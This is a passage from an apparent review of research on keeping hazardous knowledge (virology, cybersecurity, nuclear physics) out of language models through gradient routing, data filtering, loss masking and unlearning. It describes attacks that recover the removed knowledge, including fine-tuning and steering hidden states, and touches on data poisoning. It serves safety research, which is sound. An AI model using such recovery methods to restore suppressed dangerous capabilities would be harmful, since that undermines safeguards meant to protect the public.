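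The close match depends partly on the probability of 0.3 with which restricted stories updated the shared parameters. When Roland and colleagues raised this probability from 0 to 1, the average ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.89 for forgotten topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 for general topics. Filtering scored 0.78 on forgotten topics and 0.96 on general ones, so full routing, with a probability of 0, left the model worse than a filtered one on both. A score below the filtered model's is therefore probably a sign of damage rather than more thorough removal.

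GRAM also worked with more modules. Roland and colleagues increased the number of restricted topics from four to 20 while keeping the topics' total share of the training tokens at 20%. The ratio stayed at about 0.9 for topics whose module was on. For forgotten topics, it rose somewhat but stayed below 0.75.

### Four dual-use domains

The next experiment, at 800 million parameters, used subjects that a developer might actually want to restrict. The restricted text consisted of papers on virology, nuclear physics, and cybersecurity and related computing, along with Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain made up about 0.25% of the training tokens. The general text was mostly educational web pages and ordinary code, but it also included 160 million tokens of other scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones. Without those, a model with its modules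 off might do badly on virology papers just because it had never seen citations or equations in that format.

Roland and colleagues averaged the results over five configurations, one with no restricted domain and four with a single restricted domain. GRAM nearly matched filtering on forgotten domains, with a compute ratio of 0.54 compared with 0.53 for the filtered models, but did slightly worse on general text, with 0.96 compared with 0.99. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its probabilities evenly over forget text, scored even lower on forgotten domains, at 0.46, but fine-tuning restored most of the lost ability.

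On retained domains, GRAM's ratio is 0.97 and the filtered models' is 0.82, but this comparison isn't quite fair. Each parameter update in the baseline combined general and restricted text, while each update in the other models of this size used only one kind. When Roland and colleagues examined this difference at 200 million parameters, it was enough to lower an ordinary model's ratio on retained domains from 1.00 to 0.76. They had compensated for this in GRAM by sampling the restricted text three or four times as often. The filtered models' lower ratio may therefore reflect how they were updated more than any weakness of filtering. Roland and colleagues also suggest that GRAM benefits from learning the four domains together.

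GRAM's ratio averages 0.54 but varies widely between domains. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. If those ratios are about the same in the other configurations, the average implies a ratio of roughly 0.69 for virology when its module is off.

Differences in labelling probably explain much of this spread. Roland and colleagues removed Lisp from the general code, so the shared parameters had little chance to learn it there. For the other domains they labelled whole datasets, so a web page about influenza or computer passwords counted as general text. The "filtered" models were never trained on the restricted virology papers, but they were probably trained on many web pages about viruses. GRAM matches these models well, but to produce a model without knowledge of virology, a developer would have to label much more than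 the journal papers.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model had 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Virology was the retained domain in every run, and their figures below are averages over the other three domains.

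| Parameters | Filtering: compute ratio on forgotten domains | GRAM: compute ratio on forgotten domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 | 0.704 | 0.039 |
| 200 million | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.027 |
| 800 million | 0.491 | 0.494 | 0.003 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.001 |

GRAM gets closer to filtering as the models grow, and by 800 million parameters the two are practically the same. On general text, GRAM stays slightly behind filtering, scoring 0.957 against 0.977 at the largest size. The models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters were each trained only once, so small differences between them mean little.

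With both methods, the gap to the baseline also widens as the models grow. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by getting better at language in general, which they can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its progress on cybersecurity has to come from cybersecurity papers.

Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger ablated models are still better at the forgotten domains than smaller ones. The trend is easy to misread as the opposite because it compares each model with a baseline that also improves with size. A baseline of 5 billion parameters that is 42% of the way through training is much better than a finished one of 50 million. Misuse depends on how much the ablated model can do, so in this respect the larger models are worse.

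At the largest size, GRAM's ratio on virology with the module on jumped to 1.51, while the filtered model's was 1.01. The jump comes from a change in the training setup. At this size only, Roland and colleagues let each update combine different kinds of text, so they no longer needed to sample the restricted text as heavily, but they hadn't reduced the sampling. They expect that with better settings, GRAM would score about the same as the filtered model.

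Even the largest of these models is far smaller than the ones people worry about, and all these comparisons rest on loss. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, and Roland and colleagues didn't run task-based tests either. Loss usually predicts performance on tasks quite well, but it averages over every token. In a paper about growing a virus, only a few tokens may contain the details that determine whether an attempt succeeds, and two models with the same average loss could differ on those tokens.

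### A filtered model with an adapter

The strongest competitor to GRAM in these experiments is a much simpler procedure, in which the developer trains a base model on general text only, freezes it, and adds a separate LoRA adapter for each restricted domain. A user with permission to use virology gets the base model with the virology adapter, and everyone else gets the base model alone. Roland and colleagues gave the adapters as many parameters as GRAM's modules and used as much computation for the whole procedure as for GRAM.

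| Model | General text | Retained domains | Forgotten domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, 800 million parameters | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 |
| Base model with LoRA, 800 million | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 |
| GRAM, 5 billion | 0.957 | 1.506 | 0.420 |
| Base model with LoRA, 5 billion | 0.942 | 1.048 | 0.410 |

Apart from the 1.506, the differences are small. LoRA does slightly better on forgotten domains and slightly worse on general text at all seven model sizes. Roland and colleagues also tried both kinds of module with both procedures at 100 million parameters. Swapping GRAM's small MLPs for LoRA adapters, or the reverse, made little difference, so the choice of module doesn't seem to matter much.

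The option of training a base model on filtered data and adding an adapter for the restricted text later seriously weakens the case for routing from the start. If the labels are good, the base model has never trained on a restricted paper, so the developer doesn't have to show that ablation removed what the model learned from such papers. Removing the adapter restores exactly the original base model. GRAM can't guarantee this, because restricted text sometimes updates its shared parameters. A developer who never wants to offer virology to anyone can filter the data and skip the adapter.

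Roland and colleagues accept that the two methods are about equal here, but argue that their setting suits LoRA. In the main experiment, each domain had only 40 million tokens, and the models trained on the text only once. An adapter has limited capacity, which earlier research suggests can run out when there is much more to learn. Shilov and colleagues similarly cite evidence that a model may learn a subject less well if it trains on that subject only after pretraining.

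The results on children's stories give this argument some support. The restricted topics made up a larger share of that corpus, so training the adapters left less training for the base model. LoRA's ratio on general stories was 0.84, compared with GRAM's 0.94, and on retained topics it was 0.93, compared with 0.95. LoRA also scored lower on forgotten topics, 0.69 against 0.77, but this is weak evidence that it forgets better, since its base model was worse at stories in general. However, pathogens and cyberattacks are likely to make up a small share of a developer's corpus, as the restricted topics did in the 800-million-parameter experiment, where LoRA kept up with GRAM.

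GRAM also did better than LoRA when several modules were switched on at once and when half of the labels were missing. The test with missing labels matters more for choosing between routing and filtering, because an adapter doesn't help if the base model has already learned virology from papers the classifier didn't flag.

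## What happens when the labels miss some of the flagged text?

Ablated models come close to filtered ones when every forget document has the right label, but nobody has such labels for the web. A classifier has to supply them, and it will miss some of the text it should flag. With loss masking, the model trains on a missed token exactly as it trains on any other, but with gradient routing, it may still learn much of the missed text in the parameters that the developer is going to delete.

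### How a token gets its label

Labels for whole documents are easy to find or generate, but labels for single tokens are not. Rathi and Radford made theirs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic. The procedure has four steps:

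1. Take an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, with about 16,000 features.
2. Have one language model describe each feature in words and another pick out the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford dropped the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
3. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features are far above their average activity there. One feature isn't enough, because some features for general health also respond to biochemistry.
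4. Extend the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature is active, and repeat until nothing changes.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford labelled only a sample this way and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier uses a pair of small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so that it can judge a word by what comes after it as well as before. On web text it reached an F1 score of 0.894. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags) into one number:

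F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.894 would mean that the classifier misses about one medical token in nine. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the test compares the classifier with the autoencoder's labels, which also contain mistakes. Still, this classifier beat a larger general-purpose one, which scored 0.812, and removing the tokens it flagged produced the 7000× slowdown even though it missed some medical tokens.

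### What a missed token teaches a masked model

In the masked loss, a missed token has a label of 0, so its term counts in full. Suppose the model gives "digitalis" a probability of 0.1% at some position. If another word follows, training pushes the score of "digitalis" down with a gradient of 0.001. If "digitalis" follows and the classifier has missed it, training pushes the score up with a gradient of 0.999. One missed occurrence therefore offsets about a thousand such positions where another word follows.

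Random misses also leave a representative sample of the flagged text in training. Suppose 10,000 sentences in the corpus name the drug a doctor gave for a failing heart, and 80% of them name digitalis. If the classifier masks a random 99% of the drug names, the model still trains on about 100 of them, and about 80 of those will be "digitalis". Masking has cut the number of training examples a hundredfold, but the rest still favor digitalis in about the same proportion. A model that learns from few examples could still learn which drug to give.

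A model probably learns more from a missed token under loss masking than under token removal. With masking, the model still sees "failing heart" when it predicts the missed "digitalis", even if the classifier flagged "failing heart", so it can learn the connection between them. Token removal would replace the flagged words with placeholders.

Rathi and Radford tested how much label errors matter by flipping their classifier's labels at random and training models of up to 521 million parameters with them. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise that to about 19%. The compute slowdown from filtering fell steeply with the first small increases in the error rate and then levelled off. The flips also made the classifier flag more harmless tokens, but masking those doesn't teach the model medicine, so most of the lost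 slowdown must have come from medical tokens the classifier missed.

### A stricter threshold

A developer with a poor classifier can make it stricter by lowering the probability of being medical at which a token is flagged. This catches more medical text but also flags more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried a range of thresholds with loss masking and found that stricter filtering gave a better combination of high medical loss and low general loss if the models were large enough. They attribute this to a strict filter removing nearly all of the medical text but only most of the harmless text, and to a large model being able to learn what it needs from the remaining harmless text.

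Stricter filtering made models of any given size worse at everything, so the developer needs a bigger model and more compute to make up the loss. It also works only if the classifier gives the hazardous text at least a somewhat raised score. No reasonable threshold will catch a passage that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless.

Improving the labels may take fewer resources, and Rathi and Radford have encouraging results here too. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking single tokens. In another test, a large token classifier trained on the labels of a much weaker classifier was more accurate than the weaker one. Document classifiers trained this way didn't outperform the classifiers that labeled their data.

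Rathi and Radford see two risks that better labels may not remove. First, their classifier flags text about medicine, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without looking medical. Second, a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. If so, filtering would start to help less as models grow.

### How routing can absorb what the labels miss

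Masking doesn't protect against a token the labels miss, but gradient routing may, through absorption. *Gradient Routing* proposes that labelled text first builds useful features in the reserved parameters. These features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which makes the errors on that text smaller. Since errors drive learning, the rest of the network is then less likely to learn the same thing.

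The model with two weights shows the idea in its simplest form. Both weights start at 0.5 and the forget example has a target of 2. Once routing has raised w_f to 1.5, the prediction is correct. If an unlabelled copy of the example now arrives, nothing stops it from updating w_r, but the error is zero and so is the gradient. What happens if the copy arrives earlier depends on how far w_f has got. One ordinary step of size 0.5 gives these results:

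| w_f when the unlabelled copy arrives | Prediction | w_r after one step | Share of the learning that deletion can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no labelled training yet) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.0 (halfway) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1.5 (finished) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0% |

In real training, labelled and unlabelled text are mixed from the start, so absorption would be incomplete even in this tiny model. If half the forget examples had no label and the steps were small, w_r would end up with a third of the learning. With filtering, the missed examples would train both weights until the prediction was right, and the developer would delete nothing afterwards.

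This is only an illustration, because unlabelled text is rarely a copy of labelled text and a large network has many ways to reduce the same error. But large networks may also have an advantage that the two weights lack. In the earlier example of a single neuron, the gradient on the incoming weight was proportional to the outgoing weight. A reserved neuron that already contributes strongly to predictions about medicine should therefore receive larger updates from unlabelled medical text than a retained neuron that contributes little, so a small lead could grow by itself.

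In the LessWrong post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) calls the reserved parameters a "path of least resistance". If these parameters already store a dangerous fact, the model gains nothing by storing it again elsewhere. Nardo notes that this fails if the reserved part is too small. In the two-weight model, if w_f could not rise above 1.0, unlabelled examples would train w_r to reduce the remaining error.

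### Evidence for absorption

The experiment that routed the word "California" to one entry of the hidden state gives some evidence that routing also affects related words that weren't labeled. After training, the researchers looked for the words whose output vectors were most closely aligned with that entry. "California" came first, as intended, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. This supports the first part of the mechanism, that narrow labels create broader features, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network failed to learn about these other places.

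The forest stories are a better test of that. When the researchers left some of them unlabelled and treated those as retain data, ERA removed more forest knowledge than filtering at every level of labelling below 100%. Nardo estimates from the graph that, with half of the stories labelled, the loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with ERA and about 0.3 with filtering. As with full labels, ERA also made the model worse at other stories.

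The same experiment included DEMix as a comparison, and it failed when any labels were missing. Deleting its forest expert then made the model better at forest stories. That expert had trained only on labelled forest stories, while the other expert had trained on the unlabelled ones and all the rest of the data. DEMix runs only one expert at a time, so the forest expert could not absorb the unlabelled stories.

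Shilov and colleagues trained an SGTM model on their English and Spanish stories, with every label correct. They then used new stories in both languages, with no masking, to measure how strongly each story would update each group of parameters. To compare small and large groups, they divided the size of each group's gradient by the size of its parameters. Spanish stories mostly updated the reserved parameters, and English stories mostly updated the retained ones.

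The difference between the two languages was much smaller in the retained parameters, however, which English updated only slightly more than Spanish did. If these parameters had hardly anything left to learn from unlabelled Spanish, it should have updated them much less. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of a gradient matters as well as its size. For example, a Spanish story might update the retained parameters with something about bears and picnics that is useful in either language. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it, so the gradients support only half of the absorption account. The other half depends on how well a model can still predict Spanish after ablation.

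### Measuring the leak

Shilov and colleagues trained models of up to 64 million parameters on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of Spanish translations. They moved a growing share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled pool. For comparison, they trained filtered models on the same missed stories in the ordinary way.

Filtering deteriorated quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through, while SGTM deteriorated slowly. At every rate of missing labels, SGTM left the model worse at Spanish than filtering did. It also beat masking on activations, the approach used in ERA, in both languages. However, SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final model was about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two at points where their English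 was equally good, SGTM still had the higher loss on Spanish, so its weaker Spanish isn't just a result of general damage to the model.

To express how much Spanish got into the retained parameters, they defined a quantity called leakage:

1. Train ordinary models on all the English stories plus different amounts of Spanish, and record each model's loss on Spanish.
2. Train an SGTM model with some of the Spanish unlabelled, delete the reserved parameters, and measure its loss on Spanish.
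3. Find the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinary model the same loss, interpolating between the nearest two models.
4. Divide that amount by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM missed 144 million tokens. After ablation, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is therefore:

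965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

A filtered model has 100% leakage by definition, because it learns normally from every missed token. In the 64-million-parameter SGTM model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

These figures are impressive but need careful interpretation. A model learns far more from the first million tokens of a language than from the hundredth million, so learning from 0.7% of the tokens gives it more than 0.7% of what it could learn from all of them. Shilov and colleagues also left out the calibration step they used elsewhere to keep ablation from giving some words almost no probability. If ablation did this to common Spanish words, the Spanish loss would be too high and the leakage would look too low. Leakage could instead look too high, because its definition attributes all of the model's remaining Spanish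 to the unlabelled stories, although some may have come from the labelled ones.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved part stayed the same size and so became a smaller share of the network. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, where the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the documents that a filter misses behave the same way, larger models trained on filtered data need more accurate classifiers. But the trend for SGTM covers only an eightfold range of very small models. The largest model also trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the number of leaked tokens could have risen while the percentage fell.

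### Half of the labels missing

In the largest test of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data in their experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. For filtering and for LoRA adapters on a filtered base model, they treated unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on every module for unlabelled text and let that text update the whole model.

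With all the labels in place, GRAM, filtering and LoRA had compute ratios between 0.51 and 0.54 on forgotten domains. With half the labels missing, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both rose to 0.85. The missing labels therefore weakened GRAM only slightly but removed most of the benefit of the other two methods.

This works surprisingly well, given that an unlabelled virology paper updates all four modules and the core together. Roland and colleagues report in their research summary that the relevant module learns far more from a text than the unrelated ones do. They attribute this to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

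### Does the advantage survive real mistakes?

In the bilingual, forest-story and GRAM experiments, researchers chose at random which labels to remove, so almost every missed document was similar to some of the labelled ones. Absorption works best in this situation. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of documents. It might recognise cardiology papers every time but overlook Victorian herbals because they use the word "dropsy" for heart failure.

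In the two-weight model, suppose labelled text has taught w_f everything it needs to predict a target of 2, and a missed example has a target of 3 because it contains something new. The prediction is 1 too low, and an ordinary step divides that error equally between the two weights. Similarly, the reserved part absorbs what the herbal has in common with modern cardiology, but the rest of the network takes its usual share of whatever appears only in the herbal. Roland and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking what happens when label errors "aren't random and independent from the data".

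Some existing results involve labeling errors that weren't random. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the missed biology was in articles on other topics, such as medicine, and SGTM still removed more biology knowledge than either filter. That is the best evidence so far that absorption can work with a real classifier. But a paragraph about cells in a medical article is much like one in a biology article. Nobody has left a whole subfield unlabeled to test whether the reserved parameters absorb it.

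Another weakness of these tests is that they mostly leave the missed text unlabelled, whereas a real classifier will sometimes confidently label it safe. This matters a lot for SGTM because it switches off the reserved parameters on text labelled as retain data. If the forget example with a target of 2 gets that label, w_f is off and absorbs nothing, so w_r has to rise all the way to 2 on its own. GRAM has a similar problem. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, it switched on a random module for only a fifth of the general batches, so with four modules the right one would be on for about 5% of them.

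Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem in their most thorough test, which varied both the share of Spanish that the classifier caught and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. Models trained with SGTM forgot more Spanish than models trained on filtered data at most settings. The gap was largest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish, and filtering matched SGTM only when the classifier caught all of it. But however bad the classifier was, SGTM always had a correctly labelled retain set, made up of 10% of the English stories. A developer who wants these benefits therefore needs some text that is almost certainly safe, and should leave everything doubtful unlabelled. That seems achievable, since the safe text can be a small part of the corpus.

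These comparisons also used weaker filtering than they could have. If half of the virology papers have labels, a developer can train a classifier on them to find most of the others. Rathi and Radford's results with weak labels suggest that this could work well. Absorption and a classifier both extend a limited set of labels to similar text, so a fair test would compare routing with the best filter a developer could build from the same labels.

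Routing may have an advantage over even that filter, because a classifier flags text that resembles medicine, while the reserved parameters respond to any text their knowledge helps to predict. In the country doctor's profile, for example, knowing what digitalis does makes it easier to predict that the swelling in Harker's ankles went down. If the profile is in the unlabelled pool, the reserved parameters may supply that knowledge, so the other parameters have less to learn. Rathi and Radford worry about this kind of text, but no experiment has isolated it.

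One commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, "the gears to ascension", doubted the title's claim. The commenter expected the knowledge to spread to earlier layers, because gradients pass back through the reserved parameters, and gave a 63% chance that the network would still learn noticeably more than a filtered one. The commenter later admitted to having overlooked that the post described completed experiments. SGTM's mask blocks this path for labelled text but not for unlabelled text. The measured leakage already includes anything that reaches the retained parameters this way and helps the ablated model predict Spanish.

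Sanderson objected that leading developers care a lot about performance, which routing reduces, and that filtering probably works better when the labels are nearly complete. On this view, routing is attractive mainly because developers can use it in many more situations, since labelling part of the dangerous text is much easier than finding all of it. The experiments largely support this position, since GRAM clearly beat filtering at forgetting only when half of the labels were missing. How much a developer would gain from routing probably depends more on whether the documents the classifier misses resemble the ones it catches than on how many it misses.

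## Is the capability absent, or only hidden or stored apart?

Most of the evidence so far concerns loss, but a model can have a high loss on medical text and still have medical knowledge. Researchers have also asked masked, ablated and filtered models questions, retrained them on the missing subject, examined their hidden states and given them the missing text as input. The results suggest that an ablated model comes close to a filtered one, and that masking leaves more of the capability in the model than token removal does. They also suggest that a capability can be called "absent" only in a fairly weak sense.

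### What a high loss leaves open

After RMU, a model can have a high loss on text about a subject it still knows. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to their unfiltered models for 1,000 steps, using medical papers as the forget set. In the example they plot, it raised the loss on medical text to 10.73, about three times the loss of a model trained with token removal. Guessing at random from their vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.5, so the RMU model did little better than chance. But its loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, each of about 41,000 tokens. That is too little text to teach a model medicine, so RMU must have left much of the medical knowledge in the model.

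Because masking acts directly on the loss, Rathi and Radford also used exams, which they scored in two ways. In the version described earlier, the model picks a letter. In the other, cloze scoring, they calculated the loss of each answer's full text and counted the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Cloze scoring is open to some of the same doubt as the loss, because it depends on the probabilities of masked words, although the wrong answers usually contain such words too. The filtered models scored around chance on medicine in both versions.

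Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by altering the hidden states to draw out correct answers about hazardous biology. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed with cloze scoring. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Low scores in both formats are therefore better evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than a low score in only one.

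With gradient routing, a high loss may come from the crude effect that deleting neurons can have on the scores of individual words. The calibration described earlier, in which Shilov and colleagues add a constant to each token's score, guards against this. They choose the constants to minimise:

calibration loss = forget loss + 100 · retain loss

The factor of 100 stops the calibration from improving performance on the forget text while making it worse on everything else. Filtered models are calibrated in the same way, using forget data they never trained on, so that every model gets the same help.

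An invented example shows what this can detect. Suppose a model gave "digitalis" a probability of 10% in the sentence about old Harker's failing heart before ablation, and 5 in a million after. That is half the word's frequency in the text as a whole, which is 10 in a million tokens.

| What the ablation did | Loss on "digitalis" before calibration | Loss after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the word's score by 10 everywhere but left the knowledge of where it belongs | 12.2 | 2.3 |
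| Removed the knowledge of where it belongs | 12.2 | 11.5 |

The two models look identical until someone calibrates them. Adding 10 to the score in the first row restores the original 10%, but in the second row, adding a constant can at most bring the word back to its average frequency.

Shilov and colleagues converted the calibrated biology losses into equivalent amounts of training compute, much as Rathi and Radford did. The SGTM model was as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 1% of the compute, while the two filtered models matched 4% and 5%. The SGTM figure is the least certain because they had to extrapolate below their smallest unfiltered model, which used almost 2% of the largest one's compute.

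A constant for each word can't undo suppression that depends on context. If a model lowered the score of "digitalis" only when the text was about hearts, calibration would repair very little of the damage. RMU scrambles the hidden states themselves, so it would probably pass this test for the same reason.

Roland and colleagues examined which tokens became harder to predict when they switched off one of GRAM's modules. Most of the increase in loss fell on a small number of tokens specific to the module's subject, whereas SGTM raised losses across a wide range of biology tokens. A filtered model would probably also do worst on specialist terms, because predicting them depends most on knowledge of the subject, so the GRAM result doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost little besides vocabulary. Checking whether the two models fail on the same tokens would be more informative.

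### What fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning can test whether a capability is only suppressed, because a suppressed capability may return. Much of the literature on these tests cites Deeb and Roger's 2024 paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Roland and colleagues cite it for the finding that fine-tuning on a few examples can rapidly recover what a model had supposedly unlearned.

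Suppose a model fails 100 questions about which drug treats which disease, and no answer can be guessed from the others. Someone fine-tunes it on the answers to 50 of them and then asks it the other 50. Knowing that digitalis treats heart failure doesn't help it answer what treats gout, so if the model lacks the knowledge, it should keep failing. If its score jumps, the other 50 answers were probably already in the weights, and fine-tuning removed whatever had kept the model from giving them.

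If a capability returns after fine-tuning on an unrelated subject, that is even stronger evidence that it was still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, and then tested them on hazardous biology. The filtered models did no better than before. They ran the same test on unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes text on the target subject. The fine-tuning quickly undid that protection.

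The main tests of masked and routed models train them further on text about the missing subject. This uncovers any old knowledge but also teaches new knowledge, so the speed of recovery is weak evidence by itself. It is more informative when compared with the speed of a filtered model, which should have little old knowledge to uncover.

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all 254 million parameters of their Wikipedia models on a mixture of half biology and half other articles until each model's biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model.

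| Model | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, then treated with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. To catch up, the RMU model needed about a tenth of that amount, and the ablated SGTM model needed two thirds. This is the best evidence that gradient routing does more than hide a capability. The SGTM model had trained on every biology article, but it took as long to recover as the strictly filtered model, which had seen none of them. If it had kept much of that knowledge in its retained parameters, it should have recovered faster.

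However, SGTM did not take longer, even though its biology loss started higher. It remained worse at biology than the strictly filtered model during the first 150 steps, but the gap had disappeared by the end. SGTM's higher initial loss therefore seems to exaggerate how much more it had forgotten.

Rathi and Radford ran a similar test on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical papers. For each model they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that led to the fastest recovery, so the attack was about as strong as this kind of fine-tuning allows. At the largest size, the model treated with RMU needed the least text to recover. The model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much, the one with loss masking 3 times as much and the one with token removal 13 times as much.

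It is unclear whether masking or routing leaves a model that relearns more slowly, because neither study tested both. Relearning took 7 times as much text after SGTM as after RMU, and 3 times as much after masking, but these ratios come from different studies and aren't directly comparable. For document filtering, the ratio was only 1.5 in Rathi and Radford's test but about 7 in Shilov and colleagues'. One likely reason is that medical text was scattered across most of Rathi and Radford's corpus, so their document filter left a lot of it behind. The studies also used different subjects, model sizes and RMU settings.

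Roland and colleagues compared the unlearning method MaxEnt with GRAM and data filtering. Judged by loss, MaxEnt at first seemed to have removed the restricted domains most thoroughly. They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a forgotten domain and kept the version with the lowest loss. The MaxEnt model returned to near the level of the unfiltered baseline, while GRAM resisted relearning about as well as data filtering.

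Roland and colleagues used the same small budget of half a million tokens for every model size, which complicates their finding that both GRAM and filtering become harder to reverse as models grow. At 50 million parameters, the baseline trained on roughly 2.5 million tokens from each restricted domain, so the attacker had about a fifth as much text. At 5 billion parameters, the baseline trained on about 250 million tokens from each domain, so the attacker had only a five-hundredth as much. They acknowledge that the trend is expected for this reason. A developer can use the result to predict how well an attacker with a fixed amount of text would do, but it is weaker evidence of how deeply the larger models have lost the capability.

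O'Brien and colleagues tested far more fine-tuning. They trained filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers related to hazardous biology, and the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning. But they point out that this isn't much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Good data may be harder to get than computing power. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only relatively harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. Any filtered model will eventually learn the subject if someone supplies enough data on it, so resistance to relearning is a matter of degree.

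### A worse model also learns more slowly

A model might relearn biology slowly either because it has lost the biology or because it is worse at learning from text in general. The second explanation is a particular concern for SGTM, since its final loss on general subjects was higher than that of either filtered model.

Shilov and colleagues tested the objection by using earlier, weaker checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. They used the checkpoint after 8,500 of 9,689 training steps for the weak filter and after 8,000 for the strict filter. They then fine-tuned these checkpoints on biology in the same way as before. SGTM needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, and it stayed worse at biology than the strictly filtered one for about the first 100 steps.

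General damage therefore doesn't explain why SGTM relearns about as slowly as a weakly filtered model. The control is imperfect, because an unfinished model differs from a finished one in other ways, such as a learning rate that hadn't fully decayed. The result also slightly weakens the comparison with the strict filter, because SGTM's early lead over it was shorter when the two models started with similar general ability.

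SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, but the two curves later converged. Shilov and colleagues conclude that ablation had removed some of the biology only superficially, but that recovery was slow mostly because of deeper removal. If so, part of the ablated model's extra loss came from suppressed knowledge that a little fine-tuning could restore, and the rest came from knowledge the model had to learn again.

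They also suggest that routing may create "structural interference" with relearning. If this means that an ablated model is harder to teach biology than a model that was never trained on it, relearning tests would underestimate how much biology remains in the ablated model. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models show that this can happen, since they relearned medicine much more slowly than filtered ones. But Glarou and Jaggi trained those models to do badly on medical text, which SGTM never does with biology. The concern is more serious for the version of ERA used on the forest stories, which did train the original neurons not to predict words like "tree".

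### What probes find

Unlike fine-tuning, a probe reads a model's hidden states without changing the model. Probes identified medical tokens almost as accurately in Rathi and Radford's filtered models as in the unfiltered one. The gap in accuracy was larger for small models trained with token filtering and closed as the models grew.

A model can recognise medicine even when its training systematically left medicine out. Rathi and Radford suggest that it may be separating words it has trained on from words it hasn't, much as a person who knows only English can tell that a page of Hungarian isn't English. This explanation fits token removal especially well, because a specialist term that the classifier always flags never enters such a model as input during training, so the model has little chance to build a useful representation of it.

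If that is right, it also explains why small models trained with token filtering were poor at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The document-filtered model distinguished them about as well as the unfiltered one, and all the models could distinguish papers in either field from non-medical papers.

This is the best evidence that masked models recognise medicine without knowing much about it. In the masked text, "stroke" appears near "brain" and "measles" near "outbreak", so a probe should have been able to tell the two fields apart if the model had learned even the outlines of the subject from that text. However, Rathi and Radford ran this test only on their smallest models, which had 61 million parameters, and a larger masked model might organise the subject better.

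Probes can mislead in both directions. A successful probe shows that a distinction is in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. This limitation also applies to Wang and colleagues' toxicity probes. An unsuccessful linear probe may miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form. For routed models, the nearest equivalent is the handwritten-digit experiment, where a separately trained network could not reconstruct the digits 0–4 from the wrong half of the model's list of 32 numbers. That network could detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, but 32 numbers are much easier to search than the hidden states of a language model.

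### Giving the model the missing text

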